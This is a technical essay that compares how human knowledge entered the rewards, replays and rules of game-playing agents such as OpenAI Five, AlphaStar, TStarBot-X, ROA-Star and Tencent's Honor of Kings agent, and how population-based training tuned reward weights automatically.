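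Randomising a unit's health takes little knowledge of Dota 2. Noticing that an agent has become too used to one kind of opponent may take more expertise, but that expertise is more about training agents than about the game. The scripts contain more knowledge of Dota 2, which can help early in training but may have limited the final agent.

OpenAI Five clearly needed much less training because of the shaped reward, but nobody has measured how much of that reduction depended on an expert choosing the reward weights, or how good the agent would have become without the scripts.

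### Why counting does not help

OpenAI Five used 21 reward weights, and AlphaStar used 971,000 replays. If each weight has two significant digits, all 21 fit into roughly 200 bits, about as much as 25 letters of text. But OpenAI Five's rewards depended on these weights throughout training, so a wrong sign on a common event could have ruined the agent. DeepMind, by contrast, could probably have removed thousands of similar replays without any visible effect.

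The number of replays can also understate the human contribution. Each AlphaStar agent processed about 50,000 steps per second for 44 days and used each piece of experience twice, which comes to roughly 60 million different games at 1,600 decisions per game. Even if one counts both players in every replay, human games made up only about 3% of the total. Yet in the ablation without human data, the agent would usually lose to the game's "Very Easy" opponent.

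Parameter counts don't measure human knowledge either, because a network's parameters store everything the agent learned, whether from people or from its own games. AlphaStar had 139 million parameters, slightly fewer than OpenAI Five.

A more useful measure is how much training a piece of knowledge saves and whether it changes the final level of play. To test the reward weights, OpenAI could have trained agents with three versions of its table: the experts' own, one written by beginners, and one that kept the experts' signs but randomly changed the sizes of the weights. Similar results would suggest that beginners' goals were enough. If the experts' table did much better than both others, the relative sizes of the weights mattered. Each version would need several runs, continued until the agents played at a high level, because a bad weight may do little harm until the agent is strong.

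OpenAI's win-only agent trained without shaped rewards but, as far as the paper shows, kept the scripted purchases and the randomised games, so that run doesn't show how much the scripts helped. Testing that would require a matching run with random purchases, or with purchases left to the network. Researchers would also need to try each script with and without the shaped reward, since one source of knowledge can make up for the loss of another.

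The choice of opponents also affects the results. OpenAI's 83 reference agents came mostly from OpenAI Five's own training history, so they shared its approach to buying items. Games against them could not reveal a weakness that all of them had. DeepMind's test opponents were instead biased towards knowledge of human play. A fair test would add opponents from separate training runs and people who had time to look for weaknesses.

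### A later view from an AlphaStar leader

David Silver, who led the AlphaStar team with Oriol Vinyals, later argued for relying much less on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Richard Sutton, his former doctoral supervisor, predict that AI systems will learn mainly from their own interactions with the world. Sutton's influential 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, that the biggest advances come from systems with great computing power and little built-in knowledge.

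Silver and Sutton criticise rewards based on "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. They argue that an agent trained this way cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They prefer grounded rewards, which measure what happens after the action. For a cake, a grounded reward would come from a person who eats it and reports how it tasted, rather than from an expert who rates the recipe.

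OpenAI's reward table combines real consequences in the game, such as gold, health and fallen towers, with judgements people made in advance about how much each was worth. AlphaStar's pseudo-rewards are closer to prejudgement, because the agent earns them when what it actually builds resembles a human game, whether or not the plan works.

The essay's proposal resembles OpenAI's reward table, except that it would adjust automatically. For a user who wants to become fitter, a neural network would combine signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps into one reward, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination. OpenAI's designers combined their signals by hand and rarely changed the weights, and nothing in the training adjusted them automatically when the shaped reward and the win rate diverged.

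Silver and Sutton list StarCraft II and Dota 2 among the games that reinforcement learning mastered through self-play in a simulator with a clear reward. They do not mention AlphaStar's human replays there, but their argument is compatible with starting from some human data. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 human-made mathematical proofs and then generated 100 million more.

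AlphaStar's ratings are compatible with the warning that human judgement limits an agent. Its final Protoss agent was rated 6,275, just above the 6,200 threshold for the players in the fine-tuning data, and its other two final agents were below that threshold. But DeepMind stopped training after 44 days and restricted the agents' speed, either of which could explain the result. OpenAI Five beat the world champions with hand-set exchange rates, so such rates do not have to keep an agent below the best human level.

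Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is now trying reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the new cofounders include Wojciech Czarnecki, Junhyuk Oh and Chris Apps, who all co-authored the 2019 AlphaStar paper with Silver. That paper called its use of human data "critical in achieving good performance".

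## Agents built after 2019 and the rewards they used

Between 2020 and 2023, three teams in China rebuilt AlphaStar with much less computing power, and all three kept its rewards for following z, the summary of a human game. None reported training a full league without those rewards, so their papers don't show whether AlphaStar needed them. But the teams do describe where the rewards failed, where they helped and what else the agents needed.

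Han and colleagues at Tencent built TStarBot-X, which plays only Zerg. *SCC* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2020) describes StarCraft Commander, a Terran agent from the Beijing company inspir.ai. Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, built ROA-Star, which plays Protoss. All three teams started with imitation and kept a penalty like AlphaStar's KL penalty. In its follow-up, *AlphaStar Unplugged*, DeepMind instead trained agents only on recorded human games and their results.

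| System | Steps per second used to train the main agent | Human replays | Rewards besides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar (2019) | 50,000 | 971,000 | Following z |
| TStarBot-X (2020) | About 6,700 | 309,571 | Following z |
| SCC (2020) | 800 | 105,034 | Following z |
| ROA-Star (2023) | 11,000 | 120,938 | Following z, scouting |
| AlphaStar Unplugged (2023) | No new games | About 1.4 million | None |

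### One strategy despite the rewards

Han and colleagues first copied AlphaStar's league as closely as their computers allowed, processing data at about a thirtieth of DeepMind's speed. Their main agent received the same kinds of rewards for matching z as AlphaStar's did. In several attempts, it still settled within days on one of two early attacks, a rush with Zerglings (cheap, fast fighters) or a push with Roaches (sturdier ground units). The rest of the league also built few types of units.

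The pseudo-rewards alone are therefore not enough to keep an agent's play varied. Han and colleagues suspect that their agents explored too little. They also counted the units in AlphaStar's published games against people and found that its Zerg agent seemed to make only Zerglings, Roaches, Ravagers and Queens against other Zerg players. The agent may still have been able to play other strategies, since it was not given a z in those games.

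Han and colleagues added human knowledge in two ways without changing the reward. They picked out six sets of replays, each featuring a particular unit or strategy, and fine-tuned a separate imitator on each set. Some of the league's exploiters started from these imitators. The researchers also wrote six rules for the main agent. Under one rule, the agent puts up the buildings it needs against aircraft once it has seen an enemy aircraft.

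The rules work through a penalty rather than a reward. When a rule covers a situation, training adds a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the rule's choice and the agent's action probabilities. If the rule allows only one action, the penalty is −ln π(a), where π(a) is the probability the agent gives that action. The penalty is 4.6 when that probability is 1% and 0.7 when it is 50%. Like AlphaStar's KL penalty, it requires no credit assignment.

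In week-long comparisons, the specialised exploiters made the main agent clearly stronger, and the rules added a little more. The finished agent answered Mutalisks, which fly, with large numbers of Hydralisks, which can shoot them down. It answered Lurkers, which attack from underground, with Overseers, which can see them. Han and colleagues present these responses as evidence that the agent adapts to its opponent, but their rules cover both, so the agent may simply have learned the rules.

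TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against players ranked Master or Grandmaster, though it played without AlphaStar's camera restriction. In half of these games it followed a z from a list of its 25 best. One Grandmaster praised how much its play varied from match to match, and some of that variety came from the list.

The team also concluded that the penalty for departing from human play could hold an agent back. Their imitator sometimes lost to players in the Platinum league, while AlphaStar's had reached Diamond, one league higher, so the penalty kept their main agent close to a weaker player. They added a second penalty that, during the first four minutes of each game, kept the main agent close to its own version from about 12 hours earlier. The agent then improved much faster. They never removed the original penalty, so how much it held the agent back is uncertain.

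### Exploiters trained only to win

DeepMind trained AlphaStar's exploiters without rewards for following z. Two of the later teams tried the same, but their exploiters failed to find weaknesses in the agents they were meant to beat.

Wang and colleagues give the example of the Reaper rush, an early Terran attack that is common among human players and effective when played well. Their exploiters had great difficulty discovering the attack and carrying it out well when rewarded only for winning, so the main agent got little practice against it.

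Wang and colleagues then tried "agent branching". A new exploiter starts as a copy of the current main agent and earns reward both for winning and for following one chosen z. These exploiters became much stronger, and the main agent learned to stop the Reaper rush, even against human players.

This is the most direct evidence that a human-derived reward taught agents something they had failed to learn from game results alone, but it is only a description, without win rates or learning curves for the two kinds of exploiter. Branching also changes the exploiter's starting point as well as its reward. An exploiter that starts as a copy of a strong main agent has less to learn than one that starts as an imitator, so some of the gain might have come without z.

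Huang and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they reimplemented AlphaStar. The exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. The researchers suspected that finding a weakness in a strong opponent had become too hard for an agent searching among all possible strategies.

Huang and colleagues gave most exploiters a plan, called z, and a reward for following it. One group used the plans with which the main agent won most often, to find flaws in how the main agent carried them out. The other group used the plans that the main agent followed worst. As a control, Huang and colleagues also trained a league in which exploiters usually drew their z at random from human games. The random plans made the main agent more robust than the one in the AlphaStar copy, and the chosen plans made it more robust still.

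The random-z control is a fairly clean test because the main agent's own training stayed the same. But like DeepMind's 2019 ablation, it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra input.

In the larger comparison, Huang and colleagues tested all of ROA-Star's changes together. After ten days of training, they played the main agents from ROA-Star and their AlphaStar copy against every agent from both leagues. ROA-Star won 44% of games against its hardest opponent and 84.1% on average. The AlphaStar copy won 1% against its hardest opponent and 70.2% on average.

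Exploiters that train only to win can work, since AlphaStar reached Grandmaster with them. But Han and colleagues estimate that a main exploiter in DeepMind's league could train for about 4 billion steps before a reset, while the limit in ROA-Star was 400 million. With a tenth of the training, an exploiter is much less likely to find a good attack by chance, and a human plan narrows its search. These results don't show that z is necessary at every scale, but two teams with little computing power found it hard to do without.

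### A stricter reward for following a plan

Huang and colleagues also tried to close the loophole in AlphaStar's edit-distance reward that let agents skip a plan's critical items. One of the human plans in their tests has 16 items:

Gateway, Assimilator, Assimilator, Gateway, Cybernetics Core, Adept, Adept, Stargate, Stalker, Stalker, Shield Battery, Stalker, Oracle, Stalker, Stalker, Shield Battery.

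The plan's goal is to build an Oracle, an aircraft that requires a Stargate. (Adepts are ground units, and Shield Batteries protect nearby units.) An agent that builds everything except the Stargate and the Oracle is only two edits away from the plan. If each edit takes away one point, the agent earns 14 of the 16 points for an opening without any aircraft.

The stricter reward gives a point for each correct item only until the first mistake. The same agent gets 7 points because it fails to build the Stargate, the eighth item, and it has to build the Stargate to score higher. Huang and colleagues also added a training loss that directly raises the probability of building the item the agent got wrong.

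They tested both methods on six plans, training an exploiter on each for 400 million steps. They measured how often the agent built the last item correctly after building all the earlier ones correctly. With AlphaStar's reward, the figure was zero for all six plans. With the stricter reward and the added loss, it ranged from 0.50 for a plan with Dark Templar (invisible fighters) to 0.80 for one with many early Adepts.

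The six plans were among those the main agent followed worst, so the zeros don't mean AlphaStar's reward fails in general. Wang and colleagues found that their main agent partly followed its z. The table also doesn't separate the improvement due to the reward from that due to the loss, which trains the agent on what to build next without credit assignment. Huang and colleagues plotted the stricter reward with and without the loss for one further plan.

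The agent with z in DeepMind's ablation may therefore have gained its 140 Elo points without closely copying the harder human plans. Rough imitation of many openings may have been enough.

### A reward for scouting

A plan recorded in z does not include the scouting that led to it. Huang and colleagues judged from AlphaStar's published games that it rarely scouted well and was slow to respond to unusual attacks. They used a new reward to address these weaknesses.

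They first trained a separate network on human replays to predict what the opponent has but the agent can't see: how many of each unit and building, which upgrades are under way and where the key buildings stand. Its error is the cross-entropy H, which is high when the network gives the truth a low probability. Every 30 seconds, the agent receives

r = max(H(t) − H(t_min), 0),

where t_min is the moment in the following 30 seconds when the error is lowest. Suppose the network gives a hidden Stargate a probability of 20%, and a scout then raises this to 80%. The error for that building falls from −ln 0.2 = 1.61 to −ln 0.8 = 0.22, so the agent earns 1.39.

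The agent earns reward when its prediction error falls but loses nothing when the error rises. Huang and colleagues chose this because prediction gets harder as the game goes on, so a penalty would punish the agent for the passing of time. But this makes the reward one-way, like the bonus in the bicycle experiment, and an agent could in principle let its information become outdated and then earn reward for looking again. This is less of a problem in StarCraft II, where a good player needs to keep looking.

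To test the idea, the team gave an AlphaStar-style agent both the scouting reward and the network's summary of the opponent. Its win rate rose from 22% to 52% against a strategy built on Stalkers, and by 6 to 10 percentage points against three other strategies. The agent also found new enemy buildings sooner. The test doesn't show whether the reward or the summary did more for the win rate.

ROA-Star then played 20 games against each of three leading professionals, who could study replays for weaknesses between games. This is close to the long series that Irpan wanted for AlphaStar. ROA-Star won 32 of the 60 games. It led at first, but its win rate fell as the professionals learned more about it. None of them found a way to beat it consistently. It played without a z, as AlphaStar had on Battle.net.

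### Imitation and results alone

*AlphaStar Unplugged* tested how well an agent can play when it is trained on human replays with a reward for winning but none for following a plan. Its agents could not play new games during training. They first learned to imitate the human players, and some then used the results of the recorded games to improve on that imitation.

An agent trained only by imitation reached an Elo rating of 1,380, on a scale where a strong built-in opponent has 1,000. Three agents that also learned from game results reached 1,548 to 1,578, which corresponds to an expected score of 72% to 76% against the imitator. Fine-tuning the imitator on games won by very strong players raised its rating to 1,485, so better games to copy were enough to produce over half of the gain.

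In recorded games, the result is a weak signal of how well someone played because players differ widely in skill. A beginner who beats another beginner gets +1, while a professional who loses to another professional gets −1 despite playing far better. When the researchers gave a model that imitated human players the result of each game as an extra input, and then set that input to a win, it seemed to have no effect on how the model played.

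The final AlphaStar agents scored 2,968 in the same test, almost 1,400 points more than the best of the new agents. But AlphaStar had several orders of magnitude more computing power and could play new games against a league of agents, so the gap does not measure how much its pseudo-rewards helped.

These later projects also show how little human data an agent needs to learn by imitation. Wang and colleagues trained one agent on 4,638 replays and another on 105,034. Both peaked at a win rate of just over 70% against the built-in Elite opponent, although the agent with less data got worse soon afterwards. When they doubled the amount of play in each update, the full set gave better results. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, training on a tenth of the recorded games gave almost the same win rate as training on all of them. AlphaStar's first stage of training probably required far fewer than the 971,000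 replays DeepMind used.

A system can also use human games without changing its reward. In *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II*, Liu, Pang and colleagues extracted short sequences of actions from expert games and let their agent choose among these "macro-actions". This made the set of choices about ten times smaller. Picking whole sequences also left the agent with fewer decisions to connect with the result. According to Huang and colleagues, the system needed very little computing power to beat the game's built-in opponents, which are much weaker than professional players.

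### Hand-set rewards in Honor of Kings

Tencent built the closest successor to OpenAI Five, an agent for its mobile game Honor of Kings, which is the same type of game as Dota 2. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the agent, which played with 40 heroes, compared with OpenAI Five's 17. It won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams and 97.7% of 642,047 matches against top-ranked players.

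Tencent's researchers used a hand-set table much like OpenAI's and divided it into five groups:

| Group | Rewarded events, with some of the weights |
|---|---|
| Farming | Gold 0.005, experience 0.001, mana 0.05, attacking a monster 0.1, doing nothing −0.00001 |
| Kills and related events | Killing a hero 1, dying −1; also assists, last hits, revealing hidden enemies and bonuses from two large monsters |
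| Damage | Own health 3, hurting an enemy hero 0.3 |
| Pushing | Attacking towers 1, attacking the enemy's home base 1 |
| Result | Destroying the enemy's home base 2.5 |

A kill has a positive weight here, while OpenAI gave it a negative one. The health reward also differs. The table lists it as health to the fourth power, which, taken literally, means that a hero loses 2.81 points of reward when its health drops from full to half and only 0.19 when it loses the rest. OpenAI's curve put most of the weight on the last half. The games differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the two teams made opposite choices on both points and both beat professionals, which is some evidence that the exact weights are not critical.

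The value function had a separate output, or head, for each group. Each head k learned to predict the discounted rewards of its own group, and the training loss was

loss = Σₖ (Rₖ − Vₖ)²,

where Rₖ is the return that the group actually produced and Vₖ is the prediction. The system then combined the five predictions into one estimate, V = Σₖ wₖVₖ, with a weight wₖ for each group.

For example, suppose a hero goes on to earn 2 points from farming, −1 from fights and 1 from pushing, a total of 2. A single value function that predicts 2 has no error and learns nothing, even though it may be overestimating farming at 3 and underestimating fights at −2. With separate heads, those two mistakes give a loss of 1 + 1 = 2, and training improves both predictions. AlphaStar had used separate value functions for a similar reason.

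In an ablation with equal training time and hardware, the agent with separate heads had a higher Elo rating than a baseline that estimated value the way OpenAI Five did. Giving the value function information hidden from the player also helped. The experiment compared ways of learning from hand-set rewards and included no agent trained without them, so it doesn't show whether those rewards were needed.

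The discount suggests that the five-hero agent depended heavily on intermediate rewards. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), on Tencent's earlier one-against-one agent, gives a half-life of about 46 seconds for future rewards. The five-hero agent used a γ of 0.998, which gives the same half-life if it acted about 7.5 times per second. At that rate, a win ten minutes away has a weight of roughly 0.0001. A fair test of training with only a win reward would therefore need a much longer horizon, as in OpenAI's experiment.

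The agent trained with hand-set rewards played differently from people. Human teams usually start by sending particular types of hero to each of the three lanes, but the agent seldom did. A professional coach called its division of resources "a bit weird but effective" and reported a slight increase in gold and experience after trying parts of it.

### Letting wins choose the weights

OpenAI and Tencent both had people decide how many points a kill or a tower was worth. DeepMind had already tried automating that decision before AlphaStar or OpenAI Five was finished. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg and colleagues (2018) trained a population of agents to play Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to steal each other's flag and carry it home. Each agent learned its own internal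 reward to supplement the rare reward for winning.

The method solves two problems, one inside the other. Let eⱼ(t) be 1 if event j, such as picking up the flag, happens at step t, and 0 otherwise. Let wⱼ be the number of points that the agent gives itself for that event. The inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with the weights held fixed:

choose the policy π to maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ Σⱼ wⱼeⱼ(t)].

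The outer problem is to find good weights:

choose w to maximise P(the agent's team wins | π trained with w).

The points guide the agent from moment to moment, but in the outer problem the weights on those points are judged only by whether the agent wins. If an agent collects many points but loses, its weights score poorly.

Training an agent from scratch for every possible set of reward weights would take far too long, so population-based training adjusts the weights while the agents learn. Many agents train side by side with different reward weights, and the system compares their win rates from time to time. An agent that wins too rarely copies the network and reward weights of a better one. The system then changes the copied reward weights slightly at random, and training continues.

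In a made-up example, agent A gives itself 1 point for capturing a flag and 0.1 for hitting an opponent, and its team wins 60% of games. Agent B gives itself 0.5 for a capture and 0.8 for a hit, so it spends its time chasing opponents and wins 40%. B then copies A's network and reward values, and random changes turn those values into 1.2 and 0.08. If B now wins more often than A, other agents will later copy B, so nobody has to know in advance how many hits a flag is worth.

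OpenAI's table had no such automatic correction. The method has to split the available computing power among a population of agents, while OpenAI put almost all of its own into a single agent. It is also slow to find small improvements in the weights, because win rates are noisy.

People still have some influence on the reward because they choose the list of events. The method can lower the weight of a useless event to nearly zero, but it can't reward an event that isn't on the list. In Capture the Flag, the agents learned from the screen image and the game's own points.

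The trained agents had a higher win rate than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents. Experts didn't need to set the reward weights by hand, at least in that game. The evolved rewards were still intermediate rewards, so the result doesn't show that agents can do without them. A comparable test in Dota 2 would start a population of agents with random weights for OpenAI's list of events and check whether the evolved weights resembled the experts' weights.

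### Language models as players

Some recent research on StarCraft II has changed the task. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) traces this change to TextStarCraft II, a 2024 interface that turns the game into a high-level strategy problem for language models. The model does not have to control individual units, which was a large part of what AlphaStar had to learn. The paper criticises AlphaStar for using an enormous amount of computation and for its limited ability to generalise.

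A language model has usually been trained on a great deal of human writing before its first game, possibly including strategy guides. That training may have taught it that aircraft need a Stargate, without any reward for building one. Such a model is a poor test of whether human-derived rewards are necessary, because it already contains human knowledge. According to the 2026 paper, none of the existing agents for this kind of high-level play learned from its own games in a structured way, whereas AlphaStar had done so through reinforcement learning.
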